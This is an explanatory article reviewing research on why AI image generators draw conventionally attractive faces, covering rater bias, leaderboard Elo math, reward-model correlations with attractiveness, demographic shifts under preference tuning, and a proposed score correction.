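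Kwon and colleagues suggest that safety training may instead influence who generators draw as ugly. Their prompts for unpleasant people produced mostly white men, while prompts for the opposite qualities produced more women and more people of color. Developers may have trained the generators to avoid unflattering pictures of minorities, but the researchers didn't test this, and they note that white men may be more common in the training data.

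Refusals and prompt rewriting can't explain the failures that Dinkar and colleagues found, such as the missing wrinkles. The researchers ran downloadable generators on their own computers, and for half the pictures they gave the prompt directly to the generator, with no language model to rewrite it. Filtered training data could still have contributed, because F-Lite's developers used only pictures marked safe for work.

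The remaining possibility is that the generator interprets the request correctly, but its default toward attractive faces is stronger. This best explains the "ugly" women who were beautiful with messy hair, since the word clearly had an effect but changed only the hair. A Reddit user quoted by The Persistent had the same trouble with DALL-E, where a character described in detail as conventionally unattractive "would still come out looking very attractive." Preference tuning could strengthen this default if it rewards attractive faces even when the prompt asks for unattractive ones.

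A researcher could separate the three explanations by sending the same unrewritten request to a downloadable generator at several values of w, the weight on the prompt. If the default is too strong, raising w should gradually make the face plainer. If the generator has never learned what the words mean, raising w should distort the image or change nothing. If the request produces a plain face on the downloadable generator but not when a chatbot passes it to the same model, the chatbot's rules are the likely cause.

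## How raters' liking for attractive faces enters preference data

One possible reason generators draw attractive people by default is that raters favor pictures of attractive people when comparing images. Mannering and colleagues tested whether raters do this and whether their choices could distort leaderboards and reward models.

### Real photographs presented as AI images

The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept the 47 who completed the survey and didn't withdraw. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. One version of the instructions asked for a ranking by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "your aesthetic preference."

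Each set contained two real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two faces from a generator trained on that collection. Participants believed that AI had generated all four. After ranking the pictures, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The hidden photographs get around a problem with generated faces, which can be unattractive because the generator drew them badly. A misshapen eye makes a face less attractive and is also a real fault in the picture, so a rater who marks it down isn't necessarily biased. Cameras don't produce misshapen eyes. By comparing only the two photographs in each set, the researchers held picture quality roughly constant while attractiveness varied. For each set, they calculated:

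difference = attractiveness of the higher-ranked photograph − attractiveness of the lower-ranked photograph

They averaged the differences for each participant and found that these averages tended to be above zero under both instructions (p = .0018 for fidelity and p = .0006 for aesthetic preference). The fidelity result matters more because someone judging fidelity has no reason to consider looks, while someone asked for an aesthetic preference is following the instruction when they put the better-looking person first. This seems to be a halo effect, in which raters judge a picture to be better because the face in it is attractive.

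Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect, which is reassuring because the study used celebrities and participants might have favored faces they half recognized.

The paper gives p-values for this comparison but not the average difference in attractiveness, so it shows that the preference exists but not how strong it is. With up to 20 rankings from each person, even a mild preference could produce a small p-value if most participants shared it.

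Participants also rated attractiveness after they had ranked the same faces. Someone who has just ranked a face first may call it attractive to be consistent, which would produce the same result even if attractiveness had not influenced the ranking. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they could have avoided by having a separate group rate the faces.

The photographs in the survey could also differ in quality. None carried the collection's "blurry" label, but lighting, makeup and retouching could still vary. In White and colleagues' Facebook study, strangers gave different attractiveness ratings to different photographs of the same students. Some survey participants may therefore have preferred a photograph because it was the better one, and found the person in it more attractive for the same reason.

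An earlier experiment by Makowski and colleagues, which Mannering and colleagues cite, is consistent with the fidelity result. Participants briefly saw real faces, were told that some might be AI-generated, and were more likely to judge the attractive ones real. If good looks make a face seem more real, even a rater who is trying to judge only realism will favor attractive people.

### What the preference could do to a leaderboard

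LMArena, a public leaderboard, shows a user two pictures that different generators made from the user's prompt, and asks which is better. It turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that each side should win:

expected share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

After each comparison, both ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

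new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected share)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single result can move a rating. Mannering and colleagues started both sides at 1500 and used K = 64, so the first winner gains 32 points and the loser drops 32. A side that is predicted to win 67% of the time gains only 21 points for a win but drops 43 for a loss, so its rating levels off once its wins match the prediction.

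The researchers used their survey to simulate a comparison between two hypothetical generators. From each set of four faces, they assigned the less attractive photograph to one generator and the more attractive generated face to the other, then used the participants' rankings to decide which generator won. They then repeated the comparison with the more attractive photographs and the less attractive generated faces.

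The order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, so the researchers shuffled it 10,000 times and averaged the results. (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, did the same with 50 shuffles when they used real users' votes to rate 45 versions of four generators.)

| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Average attractiveness of photographs | 34.1 | 63.5 |
| Average attractiveness of generated faces | 67.9 | 53.7 |
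| Result under the fidelity instruction | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 3 |
| Result under the aesthetic instruction | Generated faces lead by 131 | Photographs lead by 24 |
| Result with all participants | Generated faces lead by 124 | Photographs lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about two thirds of the comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−124 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.67

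The 12-point lead in the second contest corresponds to 52% of the wins. But the second contest did not exactly reverse the first, because the attractiveness gap was 9.8 points instead of 33.8, and a smaller gap should produce a smaller lead. A straight line through the two results would give the generated faces a lead of about 19 points, or 53% of the wins, if both sides were equally attractive. Two results are weak support for a straight line, but the ratings also tended to rise with attractiveness when the researchers reran the simulation for a range of gaps.

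The gaps differ because participants found the generated faces more attractive overall. If the two contests together used every picture, the generated faces averaged about 61 and the photographs about 49, even though the photographs showed celebrities.

The simulation also mixes attractiveness with picture quality, which the hidden photographs were meant to keep separate. A generated face may have been the more attractive of its pair because the generator drew it better, so picture quality may account for some of the 124 points. The published standard errors of 0.6 points account only for the shuffling, not for the chance that another 47 people would have chosen differently.

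Mannering and colleagues didn't measure the effect on any real leaderboard, where it would probably be smaller because many prompts don't involve people. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators classed 3,360 of 8,878 prompts from real users as mainly about people. If a leaderboard had the same mix, a generator that won 67% of the comparisons involving people and half of the rest would win about 56% overall, which is a lead of 45 Elo points.

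Even the 45-point estimate assumes an attractiveness gap of a third of the scale. In Alvero and colleagues' audit, the generators with the most and least attractive faces differed by about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, or 29% of its range, and most pairs were closer. The actual advantage from attractive faces is therefore likely to be well under 45 points, though it could still determine which of two closely matched generators ranks higher.

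### How reward models score attractive faces

A leaderboard rates generators and a reward model scores single pictures, but developers can fit both to people's choices with almost the same formula. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, give the usual version for two pictures with the same caption:

chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters choose the better-looking of two otherwise equal faces 67% of the time, the best fit gives that face a score about 0.7 higher. The recorded choices don't show whether a rater preferred the person's looks or the quality of the picture.

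To test whether reward models favor attractive faces, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection labeled for 40 features, including "young," "chubby," "wearing lipstick" and "attractive." They used a diffusion autoencoder, which converts a picture into numbers and rebuilds it with a chosen feature made stronger or weaker. Changing each feature separately, at four random strengths, produced 100 × 40 × 4 = 16,000 pictures.

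Five reward models trained on human preferences then scored every picture, using the caption "a photo of a face." The table shows how closely their scores followed the strength of the "attractive" edit. The third column is the correlation squared.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Variation accounted for | Two other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 46% | Chubby (−0.58), oval face (0.49) |
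| PickScore | 0.64 | 41% | Young (0.56), oval face (0.55) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 27% | Oval face (0.47), chubby (−0.45) |
| MPS | 0.49 | 24% | Pointy nose (0.49), chubby (−0.46) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 9% | Narrow eyes (−0.39), necklace (−0.34) |

Of the 40 features, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with every model's scores except ImageReward's, where it ranked fourth. Three of the models also gave lower scores to chubbier faces. Tuning a generator on those scores would reward it for making faces slimmer, and TikTok users complained about a similar change in Remini.

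The researchers also give an example of what such scores can do. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, draw an attractive face, and had OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, redraw a blurred copy of it as an unattractive one. The older picture has misshapen irises, odd teeth and overly smooth skin, while the newer one has no obvious faults. All four reward models that they tried still scored the older picture higher. PickScore gave it 20.52 against 20.03, which by the formula above predicts that 62% of people would prefer it. (This is one pair, chosen to illustrate the point.)

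The researchers also ran the 16,000 edited pictures through two models that they describe as not trained on human preference data. One was CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. CLIP's scores fell as makeup (−0.33) and lipstick (−0.31) increased, and "attractive" was not among its five strongest correlations. Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by training a version of CLIP further on users' choices, yet PickScore's scores rose with lipstick (0.51). This is good evidence that the reward models score attractive faces higher because of the preference data. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison used the exact version of CLIP from which each reward model started.

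The other control, the LAION aesthetics predictor, is less suitable because it isn't free of human taste. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of pictures, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). Mannering and colleagues saw no pattern in the features it favored, but three of the top four were blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows, which seems to reflect some kind of taste.

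The "attractive" edit may also have changed more than attractiveness. The autoencoder learned it from labeled celebrities, and if those with the label were more often young or wearing makeup, the edit would also make faces look younger and more made-up. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have altered related features or image quality. The correlation of 0.68 therefore applies to all the changes that came with the label.

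### Detailed captions and real photographs

Few users ask for just "a photo of a face," so the researchers repeated the test with other captions. The bias remained with an empty caption and with one that named the edited feature. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture, the correlation with "attractive" usually weakened, and for ImageReward it disappeared. Taste probably has less influence when the caption is detailed, because more of the score depends on whether the picture matches the words.

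In another test, closer to ordinary use, they generated 50,000 faces from detailed descriptions, using five generators, some recent and some older. They then scored each face against its description with the four models other than ImageReward. The correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and averaged 0.22. That is much lower than in the editing experiment, but the attractiveness ratings came from a predictor, whose mistakes would have weakened any real correlation.

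Real photographs avoid the faults that editing can introduce. Most of the reward models had learned only from generated pictures, so the researchers focused on HPSv3, whose training data included photographs. (Ma and colleagues had added 57,759 from the internet, keeping only those that an aesthetics predictor placed in the top 10% of their category.) HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with both human beauty ratings in the SCUT-FBP5500 collection and the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ.

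Squaring 0.35 gives about 12% of the variation. If scores and beauty ratings both follow bell curves, the correlation also implies how often HPSv3 would give the higher score to the better-looking of two randomly chosen people:

½ + arcsin(0.35) ÷ π ≈ 0.61

A 61% chance is a small advantage in a single comparison. But preference tuning applies the score to many pictures, and a small push in the same direction each time can add up.

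The researchers also tested which of the 40 labels best predicted HPSv3's scores for the CelebA-HQ photographs. They used LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors, and increased the penalty until no labels were left. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the second-to-last label, "wearing hat," dropped out at 0.25. Like the rater study, this test can't separate the effect of a person's attractiveness from the effect of a good photograph.

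### Whether the instructions explain ImageReward's lower bias

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its raters received different instructions. In their survey, attractiveness had a larger effect under the aesthetic instruction than under the fidelity one (p = .028). They expect this finding to outlast their method for correcting the scores, but the evidence for it is weaker than for their main result. The p-value comes from a one-sided test on 47 people split between the two instructions, and a two-sided test would give about .056. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a repeat of the survey could easily fail to find the effect.

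The instructions for the actual collections differ in roughly the way this explanation needs:

- Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures made from their own prompts, by personal preference alone.
- The 57 contractors who worked on HPD v2, the data behind HPSv2, were to put aesthetic appeal and fidelity first. The prompt decided only when the pictures were about equally appealing.
- HPDv3's annotators considered aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence. Before starting, they had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.
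- ImageRewardDB's annotators ranked pictures by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

The two collections that put the most weight on personal or aesthetic preference produced the two most biased models in the editing experiment, and ImageRewardDB produced the least biased. But in ImageRewardDB's instructions, Xu and colleagues define fidelity partly as whether the objects in a picture are "aesthetically pleasing," and tell annotators to give the top fidelity score to "beautiful and coordinated pictures." An annotator could reasonably have counted a beautiful face in a picture's favor.

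The procedure may have mattered more than the wording. Before ranking the pictures, ImageRewardDB's annotators scored each one from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for faults such as abnormal body parts. They therefore had to look for faults in every picture before they could act on a first impression. The software then rejected any ranking that contradicted their scores. In Mannering and colleagues' survey, participants who took longer also showed less bias, although the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

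Xu and colleagues also built ImageReward on BLIP rather than CLIP and trained it on about 137,000 comparisons, while Pick-a-Pic supplied 584,000 for PickScore and HPD v2 contains 798,000. Any of these differences could explain the lower correlation. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would need to have two groups rank the same pictures under different wording, then train identical models on the two sets of rankings.

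### Evidence from race and gender

Several other teams have tested these reward models for racial and gender bias, but not for bias toward attractiveness. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) used pictures of people in various occupations and fields of study, edited to vary features such as race, gender and age. An unbiased model should give all versions of a picture the same score. The share of pairs of versions with scores within a set margin of each other was 31% for PickScore, 41% for ImageReward and 55% for HPSv2.1, compared with 57% for CLIP and 61% for the LAION aesthetics predictor.

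PickScore may be less biased than its result suggests. Chen and colleagues found that it scores good and bad pictures further apart than other models do, so more of its pairs would fall outside a fixed margin even if it were no more biased. HPSv2.1 is also barely distinguishable from CLIP on this test, although it had the strongest bias toward attractive faces.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for sets of pictures in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even with negative captions such as "dishonest," so the models weren't just matching White faces with praise. ImageReward responds more weakly to attractiveness, but it evidently isn't neutral about people in general.

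This racial order is hard to explain by attractiveness alone. The attractiveness predictors in Alvero and colleagues' audit scored Black and African faces lowest, so reward models that simply favored attractive faces by those standards should not have ranked Asian people last.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that reward models tended to score men higher for occupations where most American workers are men, and women higher where most are women. They conclude that the models partly reward pictures for looking typical. This could also explain some of the bias toward attractive faces. Most generators draw good-looking people, so a good-looking face is typical among generated pictures, and a reward model might score it higher for that reason even if raters had no particular liking for it.

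The rater study makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mannering and colleagues showed that participants in their own survey favored attractive faces, and that reward models trained on other people's choices do too, but they did not check how often the more attractive face had won in Pick-a-Pic or HPD. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined the preference data directly for race and gender. It found that the choices in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic strongly favored White people and were uneven between men and women, and that the reward models trained on those choices amplified both biases.

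## What happens to faces when a generator is tuned to please

A reward model that scores attractive faces higher affects people's pictures only when developers use its scores, usually to tune a generator. How much the faces then change depends on more than the strength of the bias, as a small calculation shows.

### How tuning shifts the average face

Developers want higher scores without losing what the generator already does well, so many tuning methods also penalize departures from the original generator. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, give the standard result for the best balance between the two. For any prompt:

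chance of a picture after tuning ∝ chance before tuning × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to," exp is the exponential function, and β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the pictures from the original.

Suppose that attractiveness, a, follows a bell curve before tuning, with average μ and variance s². Suppose also that the reward is w × a plus other things unrelated to attractiveness, so that w is the reward for each extra point of attractiveness. The part of the formula that involves attractiveness is then:

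exp(−(a − μ)² ÷ 2s²) × exp(w × a ÷ β)

Completing the square turns this product into another bell curve, with the same variance and a new average:

new average = μ + w × s² ÷ β

If faces average 4 on a seven-point scale of looks, with a standard deviation of 1, then w = 0.3 is a mild bias. Under the formula used to fit reward models to people's choices, raters with this bias pick the better-looking of two faces one point apart only 57% of the time. Yet with β = 0.5, tuning raises the average to 4 + 0.3 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 4.6, and the share of faces above 6 rises from about 2% to 8%. With β = 5, the average would be only 4.06, so the same preference data can produce obvious idealization or almost none, depending on β.

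The variance matters because this kind of tuning makes some of the generator's existing pictures more common. If a generator draws nearly the same face every time, the tuning can change little.

In this toy model, the spread of attractiveness stays the same and the whole range of faces moves up, but real tuning can narrow the range. Zhu and colleagues show that if developers treat the tuned generator as the new starting point and tune it again, the effects add up, and after K rounds the exponent is K × reward ÷ β. Three rounds would bring the average in the example to 5.8. After many rounds, the generator would produce almost only the pictures with the highest possible scores, where any mistake in the reward model does the most damage. This doesn't happen with the bell curve because it has no upper limit. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, applied throughout, for moving away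 from the generator's original version.

Some methods have no such penalty. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called DRaFT, whose stated goal is the highest average reward. When the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw animals that scored well with an aesthetics predictor, the pictures first improved and then became nearly identical. Without a penalty, the size of the shift depends mainly on when the developers stop training.

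### Three epochs of tuning

Mannering and colleagues used DRaFT and a similar method, AlignProp, to test how tuning changes faces. Both methods work backward from a reward model's score to adjust the generator.

The researchers used AlignProp to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1's scores, with prompts from the HPD collection. They used DRaFT to tune a generator that draws only celebrity-style faces, with PickScore and the same caption for every picture. Each run lasted three epochs, or passes through the training material. After each epoch, the generator drew 5,000 pictures, and an attractiveness predictor scored them from 0 to 1. The researchers had trained the predictor on the "attractive" labels in CelebA, the larger collection from which CelebA-HQ comes.

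Average attractiveness rose over the three epochs in both runs. The scores also varied less, though Mannering and colleagues point out that this is partly because the scores were approaching the top of the scale.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attractiveness and reward, because the generators before and after tuning differ only in the tuning, so the tuning must have caused the rise. It is less clear which part of the reward was responsible. In the sample pictures, tuning also removed drawing faults, and a predictor may give a cleanly drawn face a higher score even if the person is no better-looking. A third run, with a reward for matching the prompt or for sharpness alone, would have helped separate the two explanations.

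### Tuning against the prompt

Neither run shows what happens when the user asks for a plain face. For that, Mannering and colleagues used a method that improves one picture at a time. The random noise from which a generator starts influences what it draws. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, leave the generator unchanged and adjust the noise instead:

- The generator turns the noise into a picture in a single step.
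- One or more reward models score the picture.
- The procedure works backward to find a small change in the noise that would raise the score, and repeats this up to 50 times.

A separate term keeps the noise close to what the generator would normally receive. The whole procedure takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture.

Mannering and colleagues made 5,000 pictures with each of three generators, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. The table gives the averages for two of the generators.

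| Generator | Attractiveness before | Attractiveness after | HPSv2.1 score before | HPSv2.1 score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

The third generator, SD-Turbo, also began with unattractive faces and ended with more attractive ones. Predicted attractiveness rose by about 5 standard deviations for PixArt-α, leaving almost no overlap between the starting and final faces, and by about 1 for SDXL-Turbo. SDXL-Turbo had less room to rise because its faces started near the middle of the predictor's scale, although the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

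HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward a picture for matching its prompt, so a handsome face should have lost points here. In terms of the toy model, suppose that each extra point of attractiveness costs v points for a poorer match. The net push is then w − v, and a sensible reward model would make v larger than w for this prompt. The scores rose as the faces became more attractive, which suggests that w was larger. (Better picture quality may account for some of the rise in the scores.)

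In a smaller test, the researchers ran PixArt-α for 50 steps with prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. Attractiveness rose for all three prompts, and nearly all the faces ended up very attractive. Mannering and colleagues conclude that preference alignment effectively removes the ability to generate unattractive faces.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. ReNO doesn't change the generator, so turning it off would bring back the plain faces. Eyring and colleagues also recommend combining several reward models, because a single model's faults can inflate a picture's score, but this test used only HPSv2.1. The direct test would be to give the "unattractive" prompt to a generator before and after tuning, which Mannering and colleagues did not report doing. Their result does show that HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to pictures that don't match the request,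 and developers who tune a generator on those scores are training it to produce such pictures.

### Changes in apparent gender, age and race

Some faces also changed in apparent gender or age, which has little to do with making the same person better-looking. Mannering and colleagues ran a demographic classifier on the 300 pictures from the three-prompt test, before and after ReNO. Most faces kept their apparent gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of a split that lopsided would be far below one in a trillion. Most faces also stayed in the same age group, but nearly all that changed became younger, many of them moving into the 16 to 24 group.

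This test couldn't show a change of race, because the classifier labeled every face as white both before and after. The DRaFT run could show one, because the celebrity-face generator produced more varied faces before tuning. The researchers compared 1,000 faces made from the same starting noise before and after tuning. Again, the faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-white faces often became white.

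Abdel Magid and colleagues found a similar change of race using ReNO with the same three generators. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that said only "a photo of a doctor." They then ran ReNO with that prompt and classified the person's apparent race again. ReNO turned 89.2% of non-white faces white with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. White faces overwhelmingly stayed white.

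The reward seems to be responsible for much of the shift to white faces. When the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score instead, the non-white faces mostly stayed non-white. If any further adjustment to the unusual searched-for noise simply returned the generator to its usual white doctor, the faces should have turned white whether the score was being raised or lowered. The figure for CLIP, which has no training on human preferences, suggests that something like this does happen to some extent.

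Gender did not always shift the same way. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women in Abdel Magid and colleagues' pictures became men, and with CLIP more than 26% did. Their prompts described people at work, where these reward models tend to favor the gender that is more common in the occupation. Mannering and colleagues asked only for a face. The shift toward women appeared with HPSv2.1 and PickScore on prompts for faces, and may not hold for other kinds of tuning.

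When Abdel Magid and colleagues used PickScore to optimize pictures of people doing ordinary things, such as holding a cellphone, the share that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some of the women wore less clothing as the optimization went on, which a user who wanted only a better picture is unlikely to consider an improvement.

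Cai and colleagues tuned one video generator with several image reward models. Its videos then showed men more often or women more often, depending on which gender the reward model scored higher. Tuning also made each person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame. When the team trained reward models on preference data in which they had changed the mix of people, this could shift the generator's output too. This is good evidence that the bias passes from the data through the reward model to the pictures, at least for gender and ethnicity.

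### Youth and femininity in the attractiveness score

If tuning makes faces younger and more feminine, a predictor that gives higher scores to young women will show a rise in attractiveness even if nothing else has changed. Mannering and colleagues' predictor probably scores young women somewhat higher because of its training labels.

In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) examined the "attractive" label on all 202,599 photographs in the collection. They grouped the photographs by features that tend to occur together. In the group marked by youth, makeup and smiling, about 75% of the women were labeled attractive, compared with 28% of the men. In the group marked by gray hair, facial hair and extra weight, the figures were 6% and 10%. When they trained a model to predict the label from the other features, "young," "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" generally raised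 its predictions, and "male" lowered them. *Understanding Beauty via Deep Facial Features* (2019) reports the same pattern for makeup, youth and gender.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the changes of gender could matter. In the 300-picture test, a net 58 faces, or 19%, changed from male to female. If each gained the full difference between 28% and 75%, the average would rise by:

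0.19 × (0.75 − 0.28) ≈ 0.09

That is about an eighth of the 0.72 rise for PixArt-α, though the two figures come from different runs, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. Age could have a much larger effect. Among women, the chance of the label differs by 69 percentage points between the youthful and older groups, but the older group contains few women and the groups differ in more than age.

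One result suggests that femininity isn't the main explanation. The researchers ran the three-prompt test using the predictor's second output, which was trained on the ratings in SCUT-FBP5500. In Alvero and colleagues' audit, a predictor trained on the same ratings scored generated men slightly higher than generated women, so turning men into women shouldn't raise this score. But it rose for all three prompts. The two outputs share most of one network, however, so they aren't fully independent.

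Making everyone look younger is a form of idealization, because people generally count youth as part of conventional beauty, but a generator that turns a man into a woman has drawn a different person. Mannering and colleagues could separate these effects by reporting the rise only for faces whose apparent gender and age group stayed the same. No person rated any of these faces, so human ratings of the pictures before and after tuning would be even better.

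The choice of generators also limits the findings. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, the celebrity-face generator can't draw anything else, and the three used with ReNO are older models that trade some quality for speed. Developers of current generators use more varied rewards, and they may stop tuning sooner or penalize drift more heavily. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation for the 18 openly downloadable generators on LMArena's leaderboard in August 2026. They found preference tuning in 10 and none in 3, and could not tell for the other 5. Nobody outside the companies can easily repeat the experiment on the 10 tuned generators, because it requires a copy of each from just before the tuning.

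### A retouching tool built to beautify

Some developers deliberately tune an editor to beautify faces. *BeautyGRPO* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a retouching method from researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and the phone maker vivo. The method is meant to remove blemishes and improve skin while keeping moles, pores and the person's identity. Its users have asked for a better-looking face, so this isn't idealization, but it is a useful comparison because the method's reward includes likeness as a separate requirement.

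The team collected 10,000 pairs of retouched portraits. Three large AI models compared the pictures in each pair on skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and preservation of identity. Human annotators then checked the results, and senior experts settled disagreements. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which they then used to tune FLUX.1 Kontext, an openly downloadable editor. During tuning, the editor retouched each photograph several times with random variations, and the training favored attempts that scored above the average for that photograph. The random variations tended to leave visible noise on the face, so the team also steered each attempt partway toward a retouched picture that people had rated highly.

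Yang and colleagues compared the tool with others on 1,000 portraits from a retouching collection and 1,000 from the internet. Separately, 100 participants chose the best of five retouched versions for each of 20 portraits.

| Tool | Similarity to original (collection) | Similarity to original (internet) | Share of participants' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetouchFormer | 0.986 | 0.976 | 8.5% |
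| VRetouchEr | 0.978 | 0.974 | 6.5% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, trained on examples | 0.973 | 0.968 | 12.0% |
| BeautyGRPO | 0.952 | 0.944 | 63.25% |
| Nano Banana | 0.889 | 0.881 | 9.75% |

BeautyGRPO started from the FLUX.1 Kontext version in the third row, so the preference tuning lowered similarity by only about 0.02 while making the results far more popular. Tuning the same editor without steering it toward highly rated pictures lowered similarity to about 0.88. Both the reward and the training procedure therefore affect how well the sitter's likeness is preserved.

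Such scores miss many improvements to a face, so a similarity of 0.95 is less reassuring than it sounds. The most popular tool also scored lower on similarity than three of its four rivals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that improving a face's appearance slightly reduces its similarity to the original. Participants judged portraits of other people, so the study doesn't show how people would weigh beauty against likeness in portraits of themselves.

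### Correcting the reward scores

For ordinary generators, Mannering and colleagues propose removing attractiveness from the reward unless the prompt asks for it. Different instructions to raters might keep some of the bias out of new preference data, but this method works on existing reward models.

The method looks for a corrected score that makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

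loss = (original score − corrected score)² + λ × I(attractiveness; corrected score)

The first term keeps the corrected score close to the original, so it retains the useful information about quality and the prompt. In the second term, I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. It is zero when a picture's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

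To keep the method quick, the researchers allow only a linear adjustment, with two numbers, b and c, to be learned:

corrected score = original score + b × attractiveness + c

Suppose a reward model adds two points to a face's score as its attractiveness rises from 0 to 1, and the average face is at 0.5. Setting b = −2 removes the whole effect, and setting c = 1 keeps the average score the same.

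| | Attractiveness | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 − 0.6 + 1 = 7.4 |
| Picture B | 0.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 7.2 |

Picture B originally led by 0.8 points, but its extra attractiveness was worth 1.0. Once the correction removes that, Picture A leads by 0.2.

Mannering and colleagues learned the two numbers from 1,000 pictures by each of five generators, then tested the correction on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the average fell from 0.22 to 0.05, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.11.

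A linear adjustment could have brought the correlation on the 1,000 training pictures to exactly zero. This one wasn't designed to, because the first term of the loss penalizes every change to the scores. Lowering the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 removes about three quarters of the score's dependence on attractiveness. In the toy model, this would also cut the shift by three quarters, so the average face would move from 4 to 4.15 instead of 4.6.

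Mannering and colleagues did not retrain a generator with the corrected score or repeat the ReNO test with it, so it is unknown whether real tuning would behave that way. Tuning reinforces whatever raises the score. If people find something attractive that the predictor doesn't detect, the corrected reward could still favor it, and the generator could learn to draw it. This is a practical worry because attractiveness predictors match human ratings only loosely.

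The correction also depends on the predictor's standards, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. If the predictor underrates men or older people, the correction will subtract too few points from their pictures, giving them an advantage unrelated to quality. That might coincidentally offset part of the reward model's preference for young women.

The adjustment doesn't depend on the prompt, so it would lower a handsome face's score even when the user had asked for one. A developer would have to switch it off for such requests. The researchers tested only prompts that didn't mention attractiveness, and they did not check whether the adjusted scores still predict which picture people think is better made. If good-looking faces in generated pictures also tend to be well drawn, the adjustment will also remove some of the credit for good drawing.

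## Causes that come before preference tuning

Preference tuning can make faces more attractive, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced attractive faces without the reward models described above. It came out in 2022, before Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPSv2, which all date from 2023. In Alvero and colleagues' audit, its faces scored 1.57 standard deviations above photographs on the SCUT predictor, 1.05 on MEBeauty and 1.12 on the celebrity labels. All three figures are higher than the averages for the 27 generators. Human raters saw only four of its pictures, too few for a comparison, so the evidence comes entirely from predictors.

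The gap between its White and Black faces was 0.26 points on SCUT and 0.24 on MEBeauty, similar to the gaps of 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs. These figures are uncertain because each group had only 80 to 130 faces. Still, they suggest that a generator can idealize people strongly without widening the racial gap, so the wider gaps in many later generators may have a separate cause.

### The predictor that chose the training pictures

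Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists 595,000 training steps on "laion-aesthetics v2 5+," a collection from LAION, a non-profit that gathers captioned images from the web. LAION's founder, Schuhmann, trained a model to predict the score, from 1 to 10, that people would give a picture according to how much they liked it (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022). The "5+" collection contains the images with a predicted score of at least 5.

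Human approval had therefore shaped the training pictures before anyone tuned the generator. The same predictor can also supply the reward for tuning, as it did in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so one set of tastes can affect a generator twice.

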